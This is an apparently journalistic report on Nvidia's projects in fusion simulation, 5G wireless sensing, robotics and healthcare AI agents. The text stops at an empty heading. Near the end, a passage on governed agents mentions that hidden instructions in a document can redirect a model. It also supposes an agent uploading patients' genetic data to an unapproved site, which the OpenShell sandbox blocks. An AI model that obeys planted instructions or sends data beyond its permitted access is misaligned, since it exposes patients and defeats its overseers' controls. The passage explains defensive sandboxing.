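3. Physicists use the AI models to look for promising settings and run a pulse.
4. The system compares its forecast with the measurements and takes the differences into account in later forecasts.

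Steps 3 and 4 have to wait because SPARC is not finished. Until it runs, the project has a detailed model of the machine but no data from its plasma, so it isn't yet a full digital twin. Antipov stresses that the 20-minute forecast is a goal. The project is under development.

The partners plan to test their methods on a working fusion machine first. This will be a fair test of speed and may expose errors in the AI models, but it cannot show whether the forecasts will be right for SPARC. AI models of this kind are most reliable for conditions similar to those in their training data, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC to go beyond what existing tokamaks have done. The early forecasts will probably need a lot of correction, and it will be important to check them against the slower physics programs.

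Antipov names three programs, and cuPlasma is not among them. Nvidia announced its part in SPARC and its 30-fold benchmark together, but they are separate pieces of work.

### Whether faster simulation brings fusion power closer

Simulation has a mixed record in fusion. Livermore's simulations had suggested that the National Ignition Facility could reach ignition, the point at which the fuel's own fusion reactions keep heating it, and the laboratory expected it to do so by 2012. The experiments fell far short. More detailed three-dimensional simulations later reproduced much of the shortfall by including flaws that the design calculations had left out or simplified, such as uneven X-rays and the thin film that held the capsule in place. This supports Nvidia's argument that more computing helps, but a program that leaves out something important will still give wrong answers on a faster computer.

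The facility finally achieved net fusion energy in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy released 3.15 megajoules from the fuel. It is still the only machine to have done so, according to the Commonwealth Fusion Systems blog post *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). The company expects SPARC to be next. "Net" here means that fusion releases more energy than goes into the fuel or plasma. The laser system took about 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot.

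Several of the remaining obstacles are at least partly computational. One is predicting how a tokamak plasma will hold its heat. In 1982, researchers in Germany found that turbulence near the plasma's edge suddenly dies down once the heating passes a threshold, and that the plasma then keeps its energy much better. For decades, physicists estimated the threshold for new machines from measurements on old ones. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a team at the Swiss university EPFL published a model in November 2026 that predicts the threshold. The team has used the model to estimate how much heating SPARC and the international tokamak ITER will need. Designing targets, aiming lasers and avoiding instabilities are similar problems, in which a good prediction can prevent a failed experiment.

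Neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion knock atoms out of place in the reactor walls, making the walls brittle and radioactive. Simulations can suggest which alloys might last, but engineers need to expose samples to such neutrons for years to be sure, and no existing facility can reproduce the conditions in a fusion power plant.

Getting enough fuel is just as difficult. A plant that produces 1,000 megawatts of fusion power around the clock would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, more than the world's entire civilian stock. Half of any stored tritium decays in about 12 years. Plants will have to make their own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons hit it. Savannah River's modeling could help engineers design this system and keep losses low, but someone still has to build one and show that it makes at least as much tritium as the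 plant burns.

The engineering problems depend on the approach. The National Ignition Facility fires a few hundred shots a year, while a laser-driven power plant would need to fire about ten a second, each at a new target. Pacific Fusion will have to replace its targets and clear the debris after every pulse. A tokamak has to remove large amounts of heat from a small part of its wall. Simulation helps with all of these problems, but the deciding test will be whether the equipment can run for months without breaking.

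Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced in July that it had raised $4 billion in total, and SPARC is only the step before ARC, its planned power plant. Computing time is likely to be a small part of such a budget, and a simulation that prevents one serious design mistake could save far more than it costs. This is probably the best economic argument for Nvidia's software.

How much time cuPlasma saves depends on what else a project has to wait for. Suppose a team spends four months simulating a new target, five months making it and three months waiting for its turn on the machine. With cuPlasma the simulation takes four days, and the whole cycle falls from twelve months to a little over eight. The simulation is 30 times as fast, but the team is only about one and a half times as fast. The benefit could be greater if the team uses the extra computing to find a design that works on the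 first try instead of the third.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems has published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC (Proctor, 2026, *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*). Results from SPARC will be a much stronger test of the company's predictions. About 70% of fusion companies still expect the private industry to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s (Banks, 2026, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*), but they have reason to be optimistic because they depend on investors. Even if they are right, faster plasma simulations would have removed only some of the delays, and probably not the longest ones.

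## Mobile networks that sense objects and guide machines

Nvidia's wireless projects are further along than its fusion work, because most of them run on existing 5G networks. Some do wireless sensing, which means detecting objects with radio signals. Others use the network to carry data from cameras and robots to a nearby computer that runs AI.

Wireless sensing uses changes in radio signals to infer where objects are and how they move. Signals from a base station bounce off cars, walls and people, and the echoes carry information about them. The object needs no electronics of its own, according to phone chipmaker Qualcomm's definition.

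In ordinary phone location, the network calculates where a phone is from the signals they exchange, so unlike wireless sensing, it cannot locate a person who isn't carrying one. A camera can see that person and records far more detail than radio echoes do, but it needs light and a clear view. Dedicated radar relies on the same physics as wireless sensing, but its antennas and signals are designed for detecting objects. A mobile network uses equipment designed for calls and data, which is less suited to sensing but is already on the mast.

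### How a base station detects an object

Engineers call the combination integrated sensing and communication, or ISAC. It generally works like this:

1. A base station transmits a pattern that the receiver knows in advance.
2. The receiver, which can be the same station, another station or a phone, picks up a mixture of direct signal and echoes.
3. Software compares the mixture with the known pattern. An echo's delay gives the distance it traveled, differences between antennas give its direction, and a small shift in frequency gives the object's speed toward or away from the receiver.
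4. The software plots the echoes on a range-Doppler map, with distance on one axis and speed on the other.
5. It removes clutter, such as echoes from walls and the ground, and treats the remaining peaks as possible objects.
6. It links peaks on successive maps into tracks.

Sensing uses transmission time that would otherwise carry data. Mollén (2026), of the equipment maker Ericsson, described a setup in which sensing took 4 of every 42 downlink symbols (the short units of time in which a base station transmits), leaving about 90% for ordinary traffic. The setup could separate two objects in the same direction only if one was at least 10 meters farther away than the other. This limit equals the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, so 10 meters corresponds to a bandwidth of 15 megahertz. A 100-megahertz channel, common in 5G, would reduce the limit to 1.5 meters.

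### What AI-RAN and Aerial Sense add

In an AI-RAN, the same computers run the radio access network and AI programs, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia and T-Mobile partner on AI-powered edge networks*. Base stations have traditionally used specialized chips that do little besides radio processing. An AI-RAN station does the radio processing in software on a GPU, which can also analyze video or run a language model when it has spare capacity. Answers can arrive sooner than from a distant data center, and sensitive video can stay on site.

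The main argument against AI-RAN is cost. GPUs are expensive and use a lot of power, and an operator that puts them at thousands of sites needs customers for the AI work. Nvidia offers a smaller GPU for cell sites with limited power and a larger one for switching offices. Putting GPUs in switching offices is probably easier to justify, since each office serves many sites.

T-Mobile says it is the first US operator to pilot Nvidia's AI-RAN equipment with Nokia's software. *Bullish Nvidia proclaims AI-RAN work with Nokia as EMEA telcos pile in* (Blackman, 2026) lists Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Elisa and BT among the European operators involved in similar work. Nvidia invested $1 billion in Nokia in 2025, so neither company is an independent judge of the other's products. Nokia is moving toward commercial use of AI-RAN but has not reached it, as the title of RF Globalnet's *Nokia Advances AI-RAN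 Toward Commercial Deployment And Physical AI* suggests.

AI Aerial is Nvidia's platform for building such networks. It includes base-station computers, libraries for 5G and 6G signal processing, and simulation tools. Nvidia made the Aerial software open source in 2025, and its 5G and 6G tools have since passed a million downloads, according to *How NVIDIA Open Source Tools Are Helping Researchers Build Next-Generation 6G Networks* (Velayutham, 2026). The downloads indicate wide interest among researchers but don't measure how many networks use the software.

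Nvidia released Aerial Sense, which handles the sensing, on 1 December. *NVIDIA Aerial Sense* (Nvidia, 2026) lists four places where developers can access the radio data: the user's device, the radio unit beside the antenna, the "distributed unit" that handles a base station's most urgent processing, and a system that combines radio with cameras and infrared. The tools for the distributed unit seem to be the most advanced. Developers can already write small programs that read more than 85 streams of data from it and test them on recorded signals without a live network. For the other three, Nvidia invites developers to sign up for updates.

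Nvidia reports that a DGX Spark desktop computer produces a range-Doppler map in about 2.4 milliseconds, 11 times as fast as a CPU, and that a larger GH200 chip takes 1.6 milliseconds, 17 times as fast. Both figures imply that the CPU took about 27 milliseconds. A person walks less than 4 centimeters in that time, so the CPU would be fast enough to track a pedestrian using signals from one radio. The GPU's speed matters more when one computer processes signals from many antennas while also running the phone network.

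### The 1.4-fold gain from Neural MTI

Moving target indication, or MTI, is an old radar technique for the fifth step above. Its simplest form subtracts one echo from the next, so echoes from stationary objects cancel out. Real clutter doesn't always cancel out, because trees sway and a wall can reflect the echo of a passing truck. Neural MTI is Nvidia's AI version of the technique.

Velayutham says detection accuracy is up to 1.4 times that of methods that also sense with a communications network but don't use accelerated computing. The comparison doesn't include dedicated radar or cameras, so a network could improve by 40% and still be much less accurate than either.

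An AI-generated summary at the top of Nvidia's technical post gives more exact figures: 41.2% better detection accuracy, 60.7% fewer false detections and 85 times less clutter power than "traditional" ISAC. If accuracy means the share of correct results, the older method cannot have scored above about 71%, since a 41.2% improvement on anything higher would exceed 100%. If it scored 50%, Neural MTI would score about 71%, which is useful for counting cars but too unreliable for collision warnings. The drop in false detections could matter more in practice, because staff soon stop responding to a system that keeps raising false alarms. Nvidia says the benefits of AI sensing depend on the conditions at each site.

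### Robots in a car factory

Highway 9 Networks, a Silicon Valley company, sells private mobile networks to businesses. Its robot pilot is under way at a single site, one of the largest car plants in America, according to Velayutham.

The plant's mobile robots connect over private 5G to an on-site Aerial computer, which runs both the radio network and Nvidia's Cosmos models. The models interpret the surroundings and help the robots plan routes. Many factory robots follow fixed paths and stop when blocked, but these should be able to find a way around. Doing the heavy computing off the robot also saves its battery. But the robot then depends on the connection, so it has to be able to stop safely on its own if the network fails.

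Velayutham does not report how many robots are taking part or whether they deliver parts any faster. The pilot is also not evidence that wireless sensing works. TechAfrica News (2026) reported that a platform from Highway 9 and its partners "lays the groundwork" for sensing, which suggests that sensing was planned for later and was not yet working.

### Parking cars and talking to fans

AEG's Dignity Health Sports Park, home of the LA Galaxy soccer team, is testing a system that helps staff manage parking. T-Mobile provides the mobile service and Nokia the 5G software. An application from Vaidio analyzes camera images on an Aerial computer. It counts vehicles and maps free spaces so that staff can direct drivers to them. It can also alert staff to a blocked emergency lane or a car going the wrong way.

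Serve Robotics also uses the system to run robots that talk with fans. Velayutham writes that they converse nearly twice as fast as they would with the same models running in the cloud. This is a fair way to compare where to put the computer, and shorter pauses make conversation feel more natural. Any productivity gain would have to come from the parking system, but Velayutham gives no figure for how long drivers wait, which is the obvious measure.

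Cameras do the detecting here as well. A stadium could run the same parking software over cables or Wi-Fi, so the pilot mainly tests whether one computer can handle the mobile network and the AI together.

### Sensing for government and the military

Booz Allen is piloting a single system for sensing and 5G at ten government field sites. The pilot is the clearest test of wireless sensing among the announced projects.

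Mobile networks can also sense by listening for other transmitters, which is useful for security but does not involve echoes. At the 2025 Washington GTC, Nvidia reported, Booz Allen showed R.AI.DIO, an application that detects jammers and unauthorized network users. Unikie, a software company, is developing a jamming detector for AI-RAN equipment from Nokia and Nvidia.

Two trials from earlier in 2026 are better evidence that 5G can detect objects by their effect on radio signals. In August, Verizon, Nvidia and the defense company Lockheed Martin demonstrated NetSense, which detects drones from disturbances in the signals of an unmodified 5G network (de Looper, 2026, *NetSense drone tracking runs on Verizon's existing 5G network*). A drone in open sky is a relatively easy target because little else around it reflects the signal. Verizon and Samsung ran the other trial, which involved crowds.

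### Colosseum 2.0 and the wait for 6G

Northeastern University in Boston already has a channel emulator called Colosseum, in which real radios send signals into a computer that alters them as buildings, distance and movement would. Researchers can therefore repeat an experiment under identical conditions, which is impossible on a street. The US military research agency DARPA built Colosseum for a three-year contest in which radio networks had to share frequencies without human help, with a $2 million grand prize, according to Space War's *World's Most Powerful RF Emulator to Become National Wireless Research Asset* (2019). Polese, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *Colosseum*, describe it as a digital twin for mobile networks made from interchangeable parts.

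The planned Colosseum 2.0 would add clusters of Nvidia's GB300 processors and Aerial base-station computers. Nvidia expects researchers to simulate the whole country's wireless network in under two minutes, and to check new AI models on live networks in hours or days instead of months. Northeastern forecasts up to 3,000 researchers in three years. Velayutham writes that the partners "are planning to build" Colosseum 2.0, while Northeastern writes in its announcement, which Targeted News Service reposted, that they are "building" it.

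6G is not yet in commercial service, and its specifications are unfinished. 3GPP, the international partnership that writes mobile standards, says in its magazine that it is working on Release 20, which covers improvements to 5G and early studies of 6G. Sensing moved from a research topic into the formal design of 6G during the first half of 2026, according to *ISAC Moves into Formal 6G Standardization* (Bowling, 2026).

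The car factory, the stadium and Booz Allen's sites all use 5G, so none of these trials has to wait for 6G. 6G should make sensing a standard network function, so that equipment from different makers can work together on it. It may also use wider channels, which would allow sensing in finer detail. Until then, sensing on 5G depends largely on each supplier's own software, such as Aerial Sense.

### People without phones in a crowded arena

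Wireless sensing could measure how full each section of an arena is by counting everyone there, because a human body reflects radio waves with or without a phone. Counting connected phones would miss small children and anyone whose phone is off, and one operator's network would normally detect only the phones connected to it. *Samsung, Verizon complete first AI-powered ISAC trial* (de Looper, 2026) reports that the two companies have completed a crowd-detection trial of this kind on a 5G network in Dallas.

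Detecting a crowd is much easier than detecting each person in it. At a distance of 50 meters, a network with a 100-megahertz channel and antennas that can separate directions 10 degrees apart can distinguish patches no smaller than 1.5 meters deep and almost 9 meters wide. At three people per square meter, each patch would hold about 40 people. The network might detect that the patch is full or that people are moving toward an exit, but it could not reliably pick out one person who isn't carrying a phone. People sitting still are even harder to detect, because a filter for moving targets tends to remove them along with the seats.

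The privacy risk is greater in quiet places than in the crowd. If a cleaner walks down a corridor of the empty arena with her phone in a locker, the network could follow her quite well because she is the only thing moving. In an indoor test with Nvidia's base-station software, researchers used only 5G signals to locate a moving person with an average error of 77 centimeters.

### Privacy and the standards

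People can be sensed even if they turn off their phones or leave them at home, because their bodies still reflect radio waves. Most will not know that a base station is sensing them, since it looks the same as any other. The signals can also pass through some walls and work in the dark. Radio echoes do not show faces, so a stadium operator that replaced some cameras with radio sensing might learn less about visitors. That benefit disappears if the operator matches people's tracked movements with phone records or video. Someone who left their phone behind would even stand out, because their movements would match no phone.

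The published safeguards mostly protect data after the network has collected it. ETSI's *Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026) contains the 3GPP requirements for sensing on 5G. Standards bodies acknowledge the need for consent and transparency but rely heavily on encryption, anonymization and limits on who may use the system. These measures can stop outsiders from seeing the record of the cleaner's movements, but they don't give her a way to refuse tracking.

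3GPP has also been working on a separate security report, *Study on Security and Privacy Aspects of Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2025). The participants agreed not to specify a fix for the privacy risks, as Kaur (2026) reports in *Nvidia opens up 5G sensing as standards body sets no privacy fix*. The study's narrow scope may partly explain this decision. It covers base stations that sense objects in the air, according to *The system side*, a chapter of an online guide to the standards. Sensing drones raises fewer privacy concerns than sensing pedestrians, though it can still affect the privacy of the drones' pilots.

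A network that can detect drones may also be able to detect people, so the narrow scope leaves a gap in protection. Operators could close part of it themselves. In a stadium, for instance, the base station could turn echoes into a count of people in each section of the stands and delete all other data within seconds. Without a common standard, whether operators do this depends on local law and what their customers demand. 3GPP could still write stronger protections into 6G.

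## Robots on farms, in factories and in hospitals

The robots in Highway 9's car-plant pilot mainly have to find their way around. Much of Nvidia's robotics work deals with a harder problem, handling objects. Ordinary industrial robots avoid the difficulty by repeating one motion. An engineer programs the path of a welding arm, a clamp holds every car door in exactly the same place, and the arm repeats the path thousands of times. If a door sits five centimeters too far left, the arm welds the wrong spot, unless someone has added a camera and software to correct the path.

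A general-purpose robot model is a neural network that turns camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "plug in the left cable" into movements. Developers train it on many tasks, and often on many kinds of robot, so that a user can teach it a new job with a few examples instead of writing a new program. "General-purpose" refers to the model rather than the robot's body, so the term can apply to a model running a plain arm bolted to a table, and a humanoid robot may spend all day on one job. Where parts always arrive in the same position, a conventionally programmed arm is usually faster and more precise.

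### Nvidia's robotics platform, in order of use

Language models learned from the text of the internet, but there is no comparable store of robot movements. Developers usually collect them by having people steer robots by remote control, which is slow and expensive. Cosmos, Nvidia's family of world models (AI models that predict how a scene will change), can generate some of the missing data. Nvidia describes one method, DreamGen, which works roughly like this:

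1. Developers train a world model further on videos of their own robot, so that it learns how that robot moves.
2. They give it a picture and an instruction, and it generates a video of the robot doing the task.
3. A second model estimates the joint movements that would have produced the video.
4. Developers train the robot's control model on the videos and the estimated movements.

A generated video can look convincing but get the physics wrong, for instance by showing a cup sliding through a finger. Isaac, the next part of the platform, calculates the physics explicitly. Developers build a virtual robot and workplace in Isaac Sim, then use Isaac Lab to train thousands of copies of the robot at once by trial and error. Simulated robots can drop parts repeatedly without breaking anything, but they may learn habits that fail on a real machine because real friction, wear and lighting differ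 from the simulation.

Cables and cloth are especially hard to simulate because they bend. Isaac Lab 3.0 works more closely with Newton, a physics engine that can model them. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that Isaac Lab 3.0 gets through up to 2.5 times as much training per hour as an earlier version with an older engine. The comparison is again with Nvidia's own product, and it measures the speed of practice rather than how well the robots learn.

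GR00T 2 is the model that controls the robot. Nvidia presented it in November and included it in its December release on open models, calling it a "world action model". Earlier robot models mostly predicted the robot's next movements. GR00T 2 also predicts what the camera will see as a result (易, 2026, *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, in the Chinese outlet Huxiu). For example, when a robot pushes a part into a slot, the model predicts both the arm's path and what happens when the part touches the slot.

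This lets GR00T 2 learn from ordinary videos of people, which contain no robot commands but show what happens when a hand pushes or pulls something. Nvidia trained it on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of people working with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of remote-controlled robots. In a controlled comparison on 72 real-robot tasks, adding more human video raised average progress through a task from 50% to 70%. Nvidia has published 100,000 hours of the video and planned to release the model in December.

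The last part of the platform is the computer on the machine, usually a Jetson. *NVIDIA Isaac ROS 5.0 Advances Agentic, Open Source Robotics Development* (Washabaugh, 2026) describes software that connects the Jetson to ROS, a free framework with nearly 1.3 million users. A smaller version of GR00T 2 runs on a Jetson Thor inside the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction. A hand moving at one meter per second travels about 12 centimeters in that time, so a separate, faster controller handles balance and fine corrections. IGX Thor is a related computer for industrial and medical machines that need certified safety functions.

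Companies can combine these parts with their own. The German robotics company Sereact uses GR00T and Cosmos to train its own model, Cortex, which runs on another company's robot arms, according to *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026).

### Three toys, 100 attempts each

In Nvidia's toy-assembly test, a robot tried to assemble each of three kinds of toy 100 times. 易 reports that GR00T 2 succeeded 71 to 84 times per toy on its own and 97 to 98 times with a reasoning agent. The agent, a slower AI model, planned the steps and checked progress, while GR00T 2 did the grasping and inserting. If a part fell, the agent could use other tools to deal with the problem and then continue.

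Failures fell from between 16 and 29 per hundred attempts to two or three, an improvement too large to be luck. But 100 attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, and a robot with a true rate of 94% could quite easily score 97. The baseline is GR00T 2 by itself, so the test shows the value of adding an agent, not whether GR00T 2 beats rival models. The reported results don't include how long the robot took per toy, which matters because the robot slows down when the agent stops to check its work.

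Factories need much higher reliability. If a robot completes each step of a 20-step job with 97% probability, it finishes the whole job without an error only 54% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 98%. Recovery from errors is therefore the most useful part of Nvidia's result, since dropping a screw matters little if the robot can pick it up again.

Docca writes that GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 new tasks "at least once" without any demonstrations of them. Its average success rate on these tasks was 40%, according to 易, so a typical attempt was more likely to fail than succeed. The average rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and to 95% with five. Five demonstrations amounted to less than three minutes of robot data, and the extra training took about half an hour on one high-end graphics card. For a small manufacturer that changes products often, this quick retraining may matter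 more than the toys.

Docca also says the model can transfer skills between robot bodies without robot demonstrations. In one test, a robot that had learned the task only from human demonstrations lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it, succeeding 65% of the time. In another, people used a handheld gripper to demonstrate assembling a toy truck, and a robot arm then succeeded 60% of the time. 易 points out that the robot still needs some general data on its own movements first.

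It isn't clear how long robots will need specialized models. Claude Fable 5.2, a general AI model that Anthropic released on the day Nvidia introduced GR00T 2, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, up from 27.6% for the previous version. Docca reports that GR00T 2 ranks in the top three on RoboDojo and three other benchmarks, but only among models built for robots. Speed is the best argument for specialized models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 74.8% of the tasks in another simulated benchmark, but took an average of 18.56 seconds to decide on each action. Nvidia's combination of a slow planner and a fast controller is a sensible response to that delay.

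In a live demonstration at Nvidia's Berlin conference in October, a robot showed limits in motion control, understanding instructions and stability, according to Liang (2026), in *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe*. GR00T 2 came out three weeks later and may do better, but 易 judges that it is still unproven over long periods in complex industrial settings.

### The five companies and Foxconn

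In its December summary, Nvidia credits its robotics platform as a whole and does not specify which parts each of the five companies used. The companies are at very different stages.

**Agility** has the clearest record. Its humanoid, Digit, carries plastic totes in a Georgia warehouse run by GXO Logistics and also works for Schaeffler, a maker of bearings and car parts. The company trains Digit in Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, according to Nvidia's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026). A whole-body control model coordinates the legs and arms so the robot stays upright when it lifts a load. Digit is in regular use, but on a small scale. By November 2025, after about 17 months at GXO, it had moved 100,000 totes. That is roughly 200 a day, which one person could probably move in an hour or two.

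**Boston Dynamics** has sold robots for years. Spot, which walks on four legs, is regularly used to inspect factories and construction sites, and Stretch to unload boxes from trucks. Atlas, its humanoid, is still under development. The company chose Jetson Thor as Atlas's computer and trains the robot in Isaac Lab. Its majority owner, Hyundai, plans to have Atlas sort parts at a car plant in Georgia from 2028.

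**Skild AI**, based in Pittsburgh, sells a general-purpose model meant to run many kinds of robot, including arms, humanoids and four-legged machines. Skild could therefore compete with Nvidia's GR00T, although Nvidia is also its partner and has invested in it. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) lists Skild among the developers already using Nvidia's newest robotics technology. The collaboration with Nvidia is under development.

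**Aigen** builds small solar-powered robots that drive along rows of crops, use cameras to tell weeds from crop plants, and cut the weeds out. Farmers can spray less herbicide and hire fewer people to weed by hand. The robots have worked in sugar beet and cotton fields. Yang says Aigen and others are still exploring the use of such robots for farm work. The robots are being tested, with some commercial use.

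**Rovex**, a Florida startup, is developing a robot that attaches to a hospital stretcher and moves it through the corridors. The robot is for transport rather than treatment, so it has little in common with surgical robots.

Docca writes that Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, is "applying" GR00T 2 to factory automation, while Siemens is "evaluating" the model and the robotics company Nexuni is "testing" it on laundry. This wording suggests that Foxconn may be further along than the other two, but it is probably still at the development stage, because Nvidia introduced the model only in November. Server assembly is demanding because workers have to seat heavy parts without bending pins and push flexible cables into tight spaces. Another company, MicroAGI, is using GR00T 2 on a narrower version of this problem, swapping Ethernet cables.

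Foxconn's Houston campus is to build nearly 500 racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system a month, Takahashi reports. At that volume, a robot that failed on even one cable in a hundred would regularly leave people with repairs to make. It could still be worth having if it called for help promptly and didn't damage anything.

### What "safer" means on a shared floor

Nvidia writes that its platform helps the five companies build "safer robots", which could mean certified hardware, behavior that developers have tested, or fewer injuries among workers. Nvidia has the most evidence for hardware. The German testing organization TÜV Rheinland has certified IGX Thor for safety, according to *엔비디아 부사장 "美 제조업 부흥, 인간·기계 협업에 달렸다"* (권, 2026). Halos, Nvidia's package of safety software and hardware, is at an earlier stage in humanoids. Rojas reports that Agile Robots plans to add it to a research humanoid due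 in early 2027.

Certification of a humanoid robot's computer means, broadly, that the computer can detect its own faults and respond predictably. It does not guarantee that the robot will respond correctly if a worker steps out from behind a shelf while it is carrying a tote down a warehouse aisle at one meter per second. The cameras could still fail to detect her, or the AI model could choose the wrong action even if they do.

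Test results on how the robot behaves come closer to what she needs. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to detect her and another 0.5 seconds to brake, it travels about 0.55 meters before it stops. She covers almost 1.3 meters in the same time at a brisk walk of 1.6 meters per second, so the robot has to detect her from more than 1.8 meters away. If the shelf hides her until she is one meter away, they collide. At 0.3 meters per second, with the same brakes, the robot would need to detect her from only about 0.8 meters away. The cheapest safety measure is therefore to slow the robot near blind corners, but then it moves fewer totes.

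Legged robots are harder to stop safely than wheeled ones. Cutting the power makes most industrial machines safe, but a two-legged robot may fall over, possibly onto someone nearby. The International Organization for Standardization has been working on a separate standard for robots that have to balance actively. When Digit began work at GXO in 2024, Agility kept it in an area closed to people. This protects people effectively, but it gives up much of the advantage of a humanoid, which is that it can work in spaces designed for people.

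Developers can use simulation to find dangerous situations, for example by having a virtual worker step out from behind a shelf ten thousand times, but they still have to repeat a sample of the tests with real sensors and dummies. Only injury records can establish the third meaning. Those records need to cover the whole site, because a robot that never touches anyone may still change how quickly everybody else has to work.

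### Injuries in workplaces with robots

Research on older robots gives some support to the claim that robots make work safer. *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* (Rania Gihleb and colleagues, 2022) compared US local labor markets with different levels of exposure to industrial robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers, probably because robots took over some heavy and dangerous tasks. Areas with more exposure also had more deaths related to drugs or alcohol and more mental health problems, which is consistent with workers losing their jobs or fearing that they would.

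The results from warehouses look less favorable. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran found that robots in Amazon's warehouses were associated with roughly 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more of the less severe ones. Amazon's robots bring shelves to workers, who walk less but repeat the same reaching motions at a faster pace. Digit does a different job, but a warehouse using it could similarly raise the quota for the people at the end of the conveyor.

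These are studies of existing workplaces, not randomized experiments, so sites that install robots may also differ from others in size, age or management. Nearly all the machines were arms or wheeled carriers, so the studies provide little evidence about the risk of being hit by a humanoid.

### Labor shortages and lost jobs

Nvidia's argument that robots support American workers depends partly on a labor shortage. According to 권, Nvidia vice president Rev Lebaredian told the Washington conference that 3.8 million manufacturing jobs and 300,000 construction jobs are unfilled in the United States. The manufacturing figure is almost certainly wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 400,000 manufacturing openings at any one time in 2025, and about a million at the peak in 2022. The figure matches a 2024 forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute that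 manufacturers would need 3.8 million new workers between 2024 and 2033 and might fail to find about half of them.

The shortage is easier to see on farms. US employers can hire seasonal foreign workers under the H-2A visa program only after showing that too few domestic workers are available. The government approved about 385,000 such positions in fiscal year 2024, up from about 48,000 in 2005. Weeding robots are unlikely to displace many Americans who want the work, but they may well displace migrants who depend on the income.

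The evidence that robots displace workers is stronger in factories. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 US local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. They used robot adoption in European industries to separate the effect of robots from that of local economic troubles. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

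Studies of individual companies often find the opposite. *Robots and Firms* (Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that firms that adopted robots increased employment by about 10%, while the others lost jobs. Both results can be true, because a company with robots can win customers and hire while its competitors shrink by more. A partner's report that it has hired people since installing robots is therefore weak evidence about how robots affect workers in general.

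Hospitals may be different, because many struggle to keep staff and demand for care is growing. The nearest good evidence is from nursing homes in Japan. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, by Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka (2021), uses regional differences in robot subsidies to estimate the effect of adopting robots there. Homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff, but their regular nurses earned less per month, perhaps because they worked fewer night shifts or had a lighter workload.

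Rovex's robot could bring a similar benefit by sparing hospital staff long walks behind a heavy stretcher. It would do less to prevent back injuries from lifting patients in and out of bed, since someone still has to move the patient onto the stretcher.

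## AI research agents and robots in medicine

Nvidia's healthcare announcement covers medical work as well as transport robots such as Rovex's. It groups three kinds of system in one sentence: research agents that search data and publications for the causes of disease, laboratory agents that run instruments, and medical robots that assist with treatment or carry it out. The risks range from wasting scientists' time on a research agent's bad suggestion to killing a patient through a medical robot's bad movement.

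In EconoTimes' *Nvidia executive says AI agents can help expand healthcare* (2026), Nvidia executive Rory Kelleher argues that specialized agents could help expand healthcare as the world faces a projected shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030. His examples, developing hypotheses and running virtual experiments on molecules, are research tasks that would do little to relieve short-staffed wards. The World Health Organization expects most of the shortage to be in poorer countries.

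### What "governed" means for an agent

Nvidia calls Verily Pre a "governed intelligence platform". An agent is governed if there are limits on the data it can read, the tools it can use and the actions it can take, and a record of what it did. Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits, because a language model told not to open patient records may misread the instruction or follow a contrary one hidden in a document. If the software blocks the agent's access to the records, neither mistake exposes them.

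Nvidia's OpenShell sandbox enforces such limits. Put together, the published descriptions give roughly this sequence:

1. The user writes a security policy covering the data, tools and system resources that the agent may use. An organization can manage these rules from outside the environment in which the agent runs, 杨 reports.
2. OpenShell starts the agent in a sandbox.
3. When the agent asks for access to something, OpenShell allows or blocks the request. The agent can connect only to approved outside destinations.
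4. OpenShell manages the credentials, such as passwords, that the agent needs for laboratory systems.
5. An audit log records every access request, including the blocked ones.

The last three steps come from the laboratory-equipment maker Tecan, which is adding OpenShell to its own products.

Suppose a hospital lets an agent read a table of patients' genetic variants and search one database of publications. The agent finds a website that offers a better analysis and tries to upload the table. OpenShell blocks the connection because the site isn't on the approved list, and a supervisor can see the attempt in the log. But if the hospital has approved a general file-sharing service, the agent could send the table there, so the protection depends on how carefully someone wrote the policy. The log shows only what the agent tried to access, not whether it drew the right conclusion.

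### Verily's research assistant

Verily Health began as a life-sciences project at Google. Its platform for health data and AI, Pre, is a controlled environment. In such environments, scientists usually analyze data where it is stored instead of downloading copies, which makes it easier to see which data each person used.

Verily already offers Pre and is also developing an AI Research Assistant. 杨 reports that the assistant will help researchers analyze disease risk, find genetic changes worth studying and collect the scientific evidence about them.

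According to *Verily Secures Strategic Investment from NVIDIA to Accelerate Precision Health AI Platform* (Pennic, 2026), Nvidia invested in Verily in September to speed up work on Pre and on Forecast 1.0, a set of health models that combine several types of data. Nvidia is therefore not a neutral judge of either.

### CodonFM 5B

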